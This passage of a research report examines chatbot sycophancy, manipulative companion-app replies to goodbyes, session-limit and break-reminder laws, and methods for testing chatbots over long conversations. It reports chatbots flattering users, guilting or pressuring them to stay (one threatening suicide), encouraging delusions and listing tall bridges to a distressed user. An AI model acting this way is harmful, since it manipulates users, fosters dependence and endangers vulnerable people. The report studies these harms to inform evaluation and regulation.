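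This harm appeared within eight rounds, so it did not require a long session. Knowing about the problem seems to offer little protection. Stanford University (2026) quotes Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, as saying that users know models flatter them. Yet participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, and in another experiment flattering advice had the same effect whether people believed an AI or a human had written it.

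The "dependence" in the paper's title means that participants said after one conversation that they intended to return, and nobody observed whether they did. This is much weaker than emotional dependence, in which a person needs the chatbot and feels distress without it. In addition, the comparison chatbot disapproved of what the person had done, so some of the gap may exist because criticism made people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

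Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then choose one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, saying it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one tended to praise its objectivity.

Human ratings may not always teach models to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of such ratings and found a surprisingly weak preference for agreement. In the collection where it was strongest, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. Much of the preference also concerned claims that deserved agreement.

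Whether raters preferred agreeable replies depended heavily on the source of the ratings. When users made unfounded claims about morality or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points. In a collection that recruited raters from five countries to capture diverse values, raters favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. A model trained on casual votes would therefore learn to flatter people in the kind of personal conflict that Cheng and colleagues studied, while one trained on a more careful collection might not. Developers can choose which ratings to use, so sycophancy looks less like an unavoidable result of learning from people.

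Automated training can introduce the same bias. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that rewarded values such as empathy and social harmony, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with a judge that downplayed those values. They deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows only that it can happen.

### What happens when the user says goodbye

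The obvious time for a product to try to lengthen a session is when the user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps, running 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then said goodbye. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for going, hinted at a secret, or described grabbing the user by the arm.

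| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, had no such replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them. The audit doesn't show why the other apps produced them. On several apps the researchers talked to popular fictional characters, and a possessive character may try to keep the user from leaving because someone wrote it that way. Chai, whose developer had openly optimised for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five, so the rate is not a reliable sign of how hard a company trains for engagement.

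These replies came after only four exchanges, so they do not depend on a long session, but people may encounter them more often in long ones. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of real conversations from three other sources contained a goodbye, and the rate passed 50% among the longest. Some of that rise comes from the search method, because the researchers looked for phrases such as "gtg" anywhere in a conversation, and longer conversations have more places for one to appear.

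De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Guilt and pressure had smaller effects. People stayed out of curiosity or, with the more forceful replies, because they were annoyed enough to answer back. They did not report enjoying the chat more.

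The relative increase is large, but it amounts to 82 seconds. Even if the tactic worked every day for a year, it would add about eight hours, and users' curiosity would presumably wear off long before then. On this evidence, trying to delay a user's goodbye can't turn a short session into an all-night one, though it could still matter to someone who is already struggling to stop.

In a further experiment, 1,160 people talked to the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and the curiosity tactic worked equally well in both groups. This is evidence against people becoming more susceptible later in a session, though the two session lengths differed by only ten minutes and participants had just met the companion. De Freitas and colleagues note that tactics based on guilt might grow stronger in longer or more intimate conversations.

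Most of the young adults in Chen and Hiniker's study had known their companions for months, and several described feeling responsible for them. One student told ChatGPT he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Another participant's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, no matter how often she swore she did. A Replika user who had decided to delete the app said its farewell made her doubt her decision.

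In the most alarming case, a 21-year-old Character.AI user's companion became possessive, criticised her clothes, and threatened to kill itself when she tried to end the relationship. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill character in a book, so the threat may have come from the role rather than an attempt by the company to keep her. She said she was scared to try such a relationship again.

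Everyday coaxing was much more common in these accounts than threats. Participants described companions that kept ending their messages with questions, even after the conversation had reached a natural stopping point. One woman said that arguments with her companion used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay to make up with him. These accounts are recollections and chosen excerpts from 16 people, some of whom had already posted about their relationships, so they illustrate how companions hold on to users but not how often they do so. The study also did not measure session length.

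Users may be more likely to leave an app if its chatbot responds to a goodbye with neediness or force. In a final experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,137 people read a goodbye and the chatbot's reply, then rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after a needy one and 74 after one that described physically holding the user back. It was 43 after the curiosity tactic, which had kept people talking longest, so that tactic did no worse than the neutral reply. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to drop needy and forceful replies, but not the curiosity tactic.

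## Time limits and break reminders in games and chatbots

Companies have commercial reasons to drop tactics that drive users away, but little reason to get users to end a conversation. Several governments have tried to limit sessions by law, first for games and now for chatbots. These laws also provide a rough test of whether long sessions cause harm. If they do, people should be better off once a law shortens their sessions.

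If risk rises late in a session, cutting off the last hours should reduce harm by more than the reduction in time alone would. If risk is constant or builds up with total use, a limit helps only by reducing total use. If long sessions are common among people already at risk but do not add to their risk (selection), a limit does not help at all. A limit that people evade will not help either, so it matters whether it changed their behaviour.

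### South Korea's midnight curfew

In November 2011, South Korea barred companies from providing online games to children under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. The rule ended long evening sessions at midnight, when further play would cut most into children's sleep, but it did not limit how long a session could last.

*Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used national surveys from 2011 to 2015 to compare about 142,000 adolescents aged 15 or under with about 102,000 older ones. The curfew covered only the younger group. In 2012, daily internet use fell by 3.6 minutes more in the younger group than in the older group. The difference was 3.2 minutes in 2013 and had disappeared by 2014. The curfew had no effect on internet addiction or hours of sleep.

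These averages could hide a larger effect on a few children. If one child in twenty had been playing for an hour after midnight and the curfew stopped them all, average use would fall by only three minutes. Any gain in average sleep would be similarly small and easy to miss. The survey also measured all internet use, so it would show no change for a child who switched from a game to videos at midnight. The results are good evidence that the curfew did little for adolescents in general, but weak evidence about those who used to play all night.

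South Korea's government announced in 2021 that it would abolish the gaming curfew for children. Ministries said the curfew was outdated and had no positive effect, and that they wanted to give children and parents more control (Bahk, *Korea to lift game curfew for children*, 2021). The repeal took effect on 1 January 2022 and left a system that lets parents choose the hours of play, according to ungovr's summary of the country's rules, *South Korea*.

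### China's limits on minors

China went much further. From November 2019, game companies had to stop under-18s from playing for more than 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and from playing at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021, the government limited play to 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Minors who obey the rule therefore cannot play online in long sessions.

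The largest study of these rules found no sign that they reduced heavy gaming. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed 7.04 billion hours of play from about 2.4 billion player profiles in China. The data came from Unity, a company whose software many developers use to build games, and covered the 11 weeks before and after the 2019 rule began. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. On average, 0.77% of profiles played heavily each week before the rule, and 0.88% did afterwards.

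Heavy play rose by more in Belgium, Poland, Russia and Sweden over the same weeks, so this rise does not mean that the rule backfired. Heavy play also rose after the 2021 rule, from 0.44% to 0.59%.

However, the data did not include players' ages, so the study could have missed a large effect on minors despite its size. Zendle and colleagues note that minors accounted for only 6.4% of play time in the Chinese games of Tencent, a very large games company, in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity data, and the 2019 rule stopped all of them from playing heavily, the rate of heavy play would have fallen from 0.77% to about 0.72%, which is well within the normal weekly variation. Minors' share may have been higher before the rule, but the study could still have missed the effect of a rule that worked perfectly. The study also mostly covers games from small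 developers, who may have been less likely than Tencent to enforce the rule.

Studies that asked minors directly do find that they played less after 2021. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 children with an average age of just under 11. Reported play fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day, and 93.6% of the children said they complied. These results are hard to reconcile, because 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week and the rule normally allows three. The researchers acknowledge that the children may have counted offline games, which the rule does not cover. Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, objects that such research overlooked the 2019 limits, which were already in force when the stricter 2021 rule began.

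Wang (2026), in *Restricting Video Games in China*, provides better evidence because he compared minors with young adults, whom the rule did not affect. He used national survey data from before and after the 2021 change. Minors' gaming and internet use fell sharply, although not all of them complied. In an earlier draft, Wang estimated that minors' internet use fell by 56 minutes a day, and cited reports that about a third of minors used their parents' accounts to get around the rule.

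When these adolescents' time online fell by almost an hour a day, Wang found no detectable improvement in their school results and no clear gain in study time or physical health. There were some signs that their mental well-being got worse. These results are difficult to reconcile with the idea that long gaming sessions were doing widespread harm, but they do not rule out harm to a minority. Wang's sample had fewer than a thousand people of the relevant ages in each round of the survey. His draft also cites a 2019 national figure that 24% of minors played mobile games for more than 90 minutes on weekdays, so most were not playing long sessions that could be cut.

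Some of the time that the rule freed up seems to have gone to other screen use. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, a study of rural adolescents in China, found that they spent less time on smartphone games after the restrictions, but notes that minors tend to turn to short videos instead. If the harm comes from staying up late on a phone, replacing games with videos will not prevent it.

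School timetables may also matter more than legal limits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Potential effects of a gaming restriction policy*, followed 546 Chinese students with an average age of 16 from a summer holiday through a school term to a winter holiday. The students' internet use and problematic use fell during the term and partly rebounded in the winter holiday. The gaming restriction cannot easily explain that pattern, because it allows extra play only on public holidays. The researchers suggest that meaningful activities and a stable routine may work better than restricting games alone.

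In 2022, a Chinese games industry body announced that the rules had "basically resolved" gaming addiction among minors (The China Project, *China declares underage gaming ban effective*, 2022). One of its main figures was that more than 75% of young players now played for less than three hours a week, which measures playing time rather than gaming disorder. The body also has a reason to declare success, because the government runs it.

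### The rules for chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots are milder than those on games. New York and California require notices instead of time limits, and China has combined notices for all users with stricter rules for minors.

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The section does not require operators to suggest a break, but the governor's statement, in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists the notice under the heading "Interrupt extended use".

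Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, gave a different reason for the reminder in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He argued that people who know they are using an AI still begin to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. On this view, three hours is simply how often the reminder repeats.

California's three-hour reminder explicitly tells users to take a break, but the bill text in LegiScan's *CA SB243* requires it only for users the operator knows to be minors. An early version applied to everyone, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That version also required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. This provision addressed engagement optimisation directly, whereas a reminder is meant to counteract it after three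 hours.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, say that providers must remind users to watch how long they have been using the service after every two hours of continuous use (full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). This is weaker than the Cyberspace Administration of China's draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), which would have required providers to tell users to pause.

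Lawyers disagree about who must receive this two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes it as a duty towards users who show signs of excessive dependence. In City-Yuwa's translation, the reminder applies to everyone, and the dependence condition belongs to a separate notice that the content comes from an AI. Under the narrower reading, a provider would have to detect dependence before the two-hour limit applied.

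Other parts of the Chinese rules do not depend on time and may matter more. Providers must not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, flatter users to the point of causing emotional dependence, or make dependence a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. That would rule out the "one more thing" tactic that kept people talking in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. However, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone's life or health has suffered, which is small for a large company.

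Companies have also acted on their own. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would remind users to take breaks during long sessions. Character.AI capped use by under-18s at two hours a day, then stopped offering them open-ended chats.

| Measure | Who it applies to | When it takes effect | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York law | All users | At the start, then every 3 hours | Notice that the companion is not human |
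| California law | Users known to be minors | Every 3 hours | Reminder to take a break |
| Chinese rules | All users, on City-Yuwa's reading | Every 2 hours of continuous use | Reminder to watch the time |
| ChatGPT | Users in long sessions | During a long session | Suggestion to take a break |
| Character.AI's former cap | Under-18s | After 2 hours in a day | Use stops |

### Why two or three hours?

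None of the legal texts includes a reason for its interval. The three-hour figure appeared in an earlier New York State Senate bill, whose notice would also have stated that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". New York and California may have taken the figure from each other or from a common source, so their use of the same number does not show that three hours is a safety threshold.

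Research on games and chatbots does not show that reminders should come at two or three hours. In PowerWash Simulator, players' average mood was still above its starting level when the published curve ended at three hours. The sleep experiment with teenage boys found harm from a 150-minute session compared with a 50-minute one. A three-hour reminder would have come after the boys had gone to bed, and China's two-hour reminder would have come with half an hour left to play.

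California's first reminder comes after three hours. At one exchange every minute or two, a user would have had 90 to 180 exchanges by then. Harmful patterns in a chatbot's replies can develop much sooner. In Mehta and colleagues' model, a chatbot's influence on itself nears its maximum within about 20 minutes, and Cheng and colleagues found effects of flattery within eight rounds.

Most companion users would never see a break reminder, because fewer than one in ten in the MIT Media Lab survey reported sessions of an hour or more. Targeting a minority is reasonable if the danger is concentrated in that group. But if each break resets the clock, someone who talks to a companion for 50 minutes at a time, eight times a day, would get no reminder under any of these rules, despite spending almost seven hours with it. Character.AI's cap covered this case because it counted total time across the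 day.

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a Virginia legislative commission, supports acting before the evidence is complete. It found little evidence that could establish that particular design features cause emotional harm to users in general. Even so, 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. The commission argues that waiting for science delayed action on social media, and that new laws should require companies to disclose more and should themselves be reviewed. This is a fair defence of trying a three-hour reminder, provided someone checks whether it works.

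### What a reminder can and cannot interrupt

One argument for break reminders is that they are easy to build and a user who wants to keep chatting can close them in a second. A reminder could help someone who is absorbed in a conversation and has not noticed that it is 1 a.m. If it persuades them to go to bed, they get more sleep, whether or not the chatbot was harming them in other ways.

A reminder works best for people who can stop once they notice the time. Regulators worry most about people who have lost control over their use. These people may already know how late it is, and a reminder does not give them the ability to stop. A hard limit does not depend on self-control, but the Chinese evidence suggests that many young people will look for a way around it.

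Allan Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT over three weeks, so a reminder every three hours would have appeared at most 100 times. New York's notice would have reminded him that he was not talking to a human, which he already knew, but he needed to hear that his theory was wrong. A suggestion to rest might have done more good, but ChatGPT, unlike a game, could have talked him out of it if he had asked whether he really needed a break. It had already dismissed his brother's warning.

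A break also does not help with a long conversation history if the user returns to the same thread. A reminder could offer to start a new thread, which would help at least where the chatbot does not carry memories between threads. A ten-minute pause is unlikely to make any difference to attachment that grows from day to day.

Limits can also hurt people who rely on a chatbot for support. *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that when Character.AI announced its restrictions, young users filled forums with panic and grief about "losing the only 'person' who listens". These posts don't show how common such distress was, because users who were content or indifferent had little reason to post. Distress at separation is part of emotional dependence, so it may show that the restrictions were needed, but an isolated teenager still loses a source of comfort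 on the day they take effect. That loss is a stronger argument against sudden removal than against a pop-up reminder. The same commentary praises Character.AI's decision and recommends that chatbots regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human.

Companies could test whether California's notice works using only timestamps. If it does, the share of minors who end their sessions should jump just after the three-hour mark, with no such jump among adults who do not receive the notice. A trial could also randomly assign adults to receive a reminder after one, two or three hours, or no reminder, and ask how they slept. It should measure total use over the following week too, because people who stop at midnight may resume the next morning.

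Character.AI's records could be especially useful, since they should cover the same teenagers before the cap, during it and after open-ended chats ended. Those records may soon be harder to study. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It has since chosen Smirks and Pangs Acquisition to buy its app and models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal includes $24.7 million in cash and covers 21 million user accounts, and that state regulators oppose it.

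The court hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. If the sale goes through, adult users will keep their characters and chat histories, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or the associated data. That protects the teenagers' privacy, but it also leaves the new owner without the records needed to find out whether the two-hour cap helped them.

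## Evaluating by the message or over many hours

Break reminders leave the chatbot unchanged and rely on the user to stop. Regulators could also require developers to test how a chatbot behaves late in a conversation, but would first have to choose a kind of test. The quickest scores one reply to one message in seconds, while the slowest follows real users for weeks.

| Design | What goes in | What researchers score | Main cost | What it misses |
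|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | A fixed message with no history | One reply | Expert time to write the messages | Anything that depends on earlier conversation |
| Replayed histories | A real past conversation | The next reply | Consent, and removing personal details by hand | Where the tested model would have steered the conversation |
| Simulated users | A persona played by another model | Each reply and the whole conversation | Computing, which rises steeply with length | Tiredness, lost sleep and attachment |
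| Several sessions with memory on | A series of conversations on one account | Replies in later sessions | Slow runs through the real product, with a fresh account each time | The user's life between sessions |
| Real users over weeks | Volunteers assigned to different chatbots | Mood, sleep, beliefs and dependence | Months of work and ethical review | Rare harms, and people too vulnerable to enrol |
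| Monitoring | Live conversations | How often warning signs appear | Privacy, and access that usually only the developer has | Harm that leaves no trace in the text |

### What one message can reveal

A single message is sometimes enough to expose a serious failure. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 was told to act as a therapist, then sent a message from someone who had just lost a job and wanted a list of bridges more than 25 metres tall. GPT-5 supplied the list. This failure is easy to diagnose because the model had almost nothing else to respond to, whereas the cause of a bad reply after 200 messages could lie in any of them.

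Single-message tests are also easy to repeat. A developer can send the same message to every new version of a model, a hundred times if necessary, and compare the failure rates. Other researchers can reproduce the result without access to anyone's private conversations.

Short tests also catch much of what longer tests catch. Moore and colleagues used short histories when they found a 30.0% failure rate on self-harm for GPT-5.4, and a developer would have good reason to fix those failures before paying for longer tests.

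One weakness of testing with a fixed set of messages is that developers can train a model on them, deliberately or not, until a high score means little. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced harder tests because its models had nearly reached the maximum score on the standard ones. Short tests can also be falsely reassuring. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit, assessed how chatbots respond to teenagers seeking mental health support and concluded that good replies to single messages masked failures in longer conversations.

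### The case for judging whole conversations

Some failures are visible only across several replies. In a study by Shimgekar and colleagues, a simulated user tells GPT-5 about imagining a different life that feels more real than this one. GPT-5 remarks that someone called Mira seems "like someone who's been real all along". By the tenth turn, the user wants to write out a full day of this life, "almost to prove it's real", and GPT-5 replies that it is honoured to help. Any of these replies would be ordinary encouragement for a novelist, but together they support the user's belief that the other life exists.

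Morrin, whose team also analysed the 185 reports of harm, argues that tests should judge the whole conversation. Most safety tests score a final reply after one or a few turns. Newer ones often stop at five turns, which keeps them cheap and easy to annotate, but harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Medical schools, by comparison, usually assess trainee doctors by watching them interview an actor for dozens of turns. In 2023, Microsoft acknowledged that long conversations with its Bing chatbot were more likely to stray from the intended tone, and temporarily capped their length.

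Morrin proposes that researchers report when the first warning sign appears, whether it persists, and whether the chatbot corrects itself. They could also estimate how many turns usually pass before the first high-risk reply. The same data would give the risk per message at each point in the conversation, which would help show whether that risk stays constant or rises late.

A five-turn test is clearly unrealistic, but it does not follow that a model's score over 200 turns would predict harm to users any better. Morrin suggests calibrating short tests against longer ones, which would partly show whether the longer tests add anything. If ten models ranked in the same order after five turns and after 200, developers could mostly rely on the short test to compare them. Morrin also accepts that checks on single replies remain essential for acute dangers.

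Researchers also need to test how chatbots end troubling conversations. Many models refuse abruptly when suicide comes up. Morrin compares this to a psychotherapist walking out of the room, and cites research in which ending therapy too early was associated with worse outcomes. That research was on human therapists, so it is a reason to test abrupt refusals but doesn't show that they cause harm.

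### An audit with simulated patients

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough published audit of this kind. The researchers combined five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance, agreement with a belief or a close bond with the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting users in three conversations with each of nine models, for a total of 810 conversations.

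The simulated user had instructions to stay in character and try to provoke a failure. A conversation ended when the simulated user judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns (a turn is one message and its reply). Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored each reply, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the whole conversation, for problems such as encouraging dependence. The main score, for "concerning behaviour", ran from 1 to 10.

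Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Psychologically healthy simulated users who wanted the same six things received less concerning replies. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

Concerning behaviour increased over the conversation, most steeply with mania and psychosis. But some conversations stayed safe throughout, some got worse gradually, some went wrong just after the first turn and stayed that way, and some got worse and then recovered. A test that scored only the last reply would not distinguish conversations that recovered from those that stayed safe, or early failures from gradual ones.

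The rise does not show that length itself is dangerous, because the simulated user was trying to provoke a failure and may have pushed harder with each message. To test how much the user's latest message mattered, Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation and wrote a calmer version of the message just before it. They then generated a new reply to each version, and the replies to the calmer one were much less concerning.

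In a second experiment, they replaced the concerning reply itself with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, concern scores were about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in an unedited copy of the conversation, with no clear sign that the benefit was fading. The effect is small, but it came from changing a single reply, so catching the first bad reply may help more than ending the conversation an hour later.

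The audit's claim to be clinically validated is based partly on 488 ratings by 27 clinicians. Their scores for individual replies correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49, while the scores of two clinicians rating the same reply correlated at only 0.41. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but clinicians do not agree closely about what counts as concerning. The clinicians found the conversations realistic and rated only 1% of the exchanges as clearly artificial.

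The choice of judge also affects the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average in the main audit, 1.02, but it also played the user there, and Claude models judged the replies. When GPT-5 played the user and judged the replies, it scored 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that 1.9 is still better than the next-best model's 3.02, but the 3.02 came from the Claude-run audit, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

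The average score of a conversation's individual replies correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation, which suggests that for most purposes a developer could test more cheaply by scoring replies one at a time and averaging them. But the replies came from full conversations, so the correlation does not show that isolated messages would give the same result. The University of Oxford also warns that the audit deliberately put chatbots under stress and cannot show how often concerning replies occur in ordinary use.

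### Longer simulations, memory and real people

Ten turns is much shorter than an all-night session, and extending a simulation takes a lot of computation. The tested model processes the whole history again for each reply. Over 10 exchanges, it processes 1 message for the first reply, 3 for the second, and so on up to 19, for a total of 100. Over 400 exchanges, the total is 160,000, so a conversation 40 times as long requires 1,600 times as much processing. Developers can avoid repeating some of this work by storing results between replies, but the models that play the user and judge the replies also require computation.

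Replaying real conversations has a similar problem. Moore and colleagues kept most of their histories to 20 messages, partly because eight people had to check them by hand for names and other personal details and could not feasibly do this for longer ones. They have not released the longer histories, so other researchers cannot repeat that part of the test.

Simulated users can continue for hundreds of turns, but they are not much like people who do so. A model can write as if it has not slept without its judgement getting worse, and it does not miss the chatbot the next day. Shimgekar and colleagues also told their simulated users to reply in one to three sentences and gave them no way to end the conversation. A long simulation can therefore show whether the chatbot's behaviour gets worse, but not whether a person using it would get worse.

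Neither *DelusionEval* nor the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues tested memory between conversations, which could cause harm even when every session is short. Researchers could test it by opening an account on the real product, holding ten short conversations in which a simulated user confides in the chatbot, and then sending a standard test message in a new thread. Sending the same message from a fresh account, and again from the original account after deleting its memories, would show how much the memories had changed the reply.

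Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are building simulations of how relationships with chatbots form over time, which they hope developers will eventually use before releasing a product (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). For now, the team is studying court documents, because chats are private and outsiders have little data on real relationships.

Only studies of real people can measure harm to the user. Morrin recommends asking people after a conversation how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, and how strongly they want to continue, then checking how they sleep that night. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots shows that researchers can randomly assign a chatbot's style and follow its effects. But even a trial with a thousand people would probably include very few who became psychotic.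 Morrin therefore also wants clinicians to report suspected cases and link patients' transcripts to their health records, with consent.

Monitoring a released product covers far more people, but the warning signs are rare. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If a classifier caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, about 94% of its flags would be false alarms. That share is tolerable for tracking a trend but too high for deciding which users to cut off.

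Signs of unhealthy reliance are much more common. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They looked for behaviour suggesting that a person's reliance on the chatbot was compulsive or exclusive, or was weakening their independence. Such behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages, so someone checking one random message per conversation would usually miss it. Evidence of harm to the person or their relationships appeared in 10.5% of the conversations.

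Openly available models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one configuration, although some behaviours were too rare to judge how well the models would detect them in other users. Nguyen and colleagues argue that products should respond to recurring patterns rather than isolated signals. That seems sensible, because these behaviours often occur without visible harm.

### How many replies a test needs

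A test also needs enough data to detect a change. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model's failure rate rises with a longer history as GPT-5.4's did, from 30.0% to 41.1%. If every reply is independent, the number of scored replies needed in each condition is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With p₁ = 0.300 and p₂ = 0.411, n is 288 replies with the short history and the same number with the long one.

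Replies to the same person's messages are correlated, because someone who receives one bad reply is more likely to receive another. If this correlation is ρ, then m replies from one person provide only as much information as m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent replies. The table uses an illustrative ρ of 0.05 and assumes that the short and long histories come from different people.

| People per condition | Replies per person | Total replies per condition |
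|---|---|---|
| 288 | 1 | 288 |
| 50 | 8 | 400 |
| 18 | 76 | 1,368 |
| 6 | No number is enough | – |

The self-harm conversations in *DelusionEval* came from only six people, so even an unlimited number of replies would give no more information than 6 / 0.05 = 120 independent ones. A developer could reduce the problem by testing the same conversations with and without the earlier messages, so that each person serves as their own comparison. If a fifth of the replies changed from pass to fail or the reverse, about 125 independent pairs would be enough.

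Simulated users have the same limitation. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, repeated conversations between the same kind of user and the same model had a correlation of 0.75, so three repetitions provided only about as much information as 1.2 independent conversations. Researchers would learn more by adding new kinds of user than by repeating the old ones.

Tests also need larger samples as models improve. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions in 1.2% of its replies, and detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 1,900 independent replies per condition. Each reply requires 350 messages of history, so testing soon becomes expensive.

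### Hours, turns or sessions

Hours are a poor unit for testing a model, because a model does not get tired and researchers can run a night's worth of messages in less than a night. The relevant quantities are the number of turns and the length of the history, and conversations with the same number of turns can differ considerably in length. In the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a user's message and the chatbot's reply together averaged about 59 words. A general-purpose chatbot can write several hundred words in a single reply, so 50 exchanges with it may produce a much longer history than 50 on a companion app.

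Hours do matter for the user, because someone who chats until 4 a.m. loses sleep whether they send 40 messages or 400. Attachment and memory depend more on the number of sessions and the time between them.

The donated chats also show why no single test length suits everyone. Among the 63 people whose records had usable timestamps, the median history covered two sessions within about two and a half hours, but the average was almost 28 sessions over 92 days. A two-session test would reflect how the typical donor used the chatbot but not how heavy users did. Researchers should record turns, history length, hours and sessions separately, and report results for each.

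### What developers test now

In 2025, OpenAI created tests specifically for emotional reliance. In its October addendum to the GPT-5 system card, it describes a set of tests that check whether replies break its rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. A month later, OpenAI reported that its pre-release tests for GPT-5.1 were typically very long conversations that included bad replies from earlier models. This method resembles that of *DelusionEval* and has the same drawback. The company also began measuring how often problems occur in live use.

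The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra describes tests based on difficult real conversations. In some of these conversations, which concern self-harm or violence, typically no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. OpenAI also ran these tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, which is a step towards testing across sessions.

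A separate set of tests covers users under 18 and includes emotional reliance. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra scored better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories for this age group. The scores measure whether replies follow OpenAI's rules, but not whether teenagers become less dependent.

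An overall score also cannot show whether a model gets worse as a conversation continues. According to Morrin, OpenAI published a more useful result in October 2025, a graph from a 40-turn test of conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version was more stable. If every developer published such a graph for each new model, outsiders could check whether undesirable replies become more common late in a conversation.

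Anthropic tests both single messages and longer conversations. In December 2025, it published results on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. Morrin infers that the longer tests of suicide and self-harm ran to about 15 turns, and notes that the company gave only overall scores. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported high rates of harmless replies to single harmful requests. In longer conversations, the model did about as well as its predecessor, but its replies meant to reduce harm sometimes gave more detail than desirable.

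The model and the product also need separate tests. Claude Fable 5 responded less well than earlier models to people discussing suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic dealt with this largely by changing the instructions that its own app, claude.ai, gives the model. Another company's companion app built on the same model would not automatically have those instructions. OpenAI runs its main safety tests without the product's extra safeguards, so the results show how the model behaves but not what a ChatGPT user would receive.

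### What a layered protocol would contain

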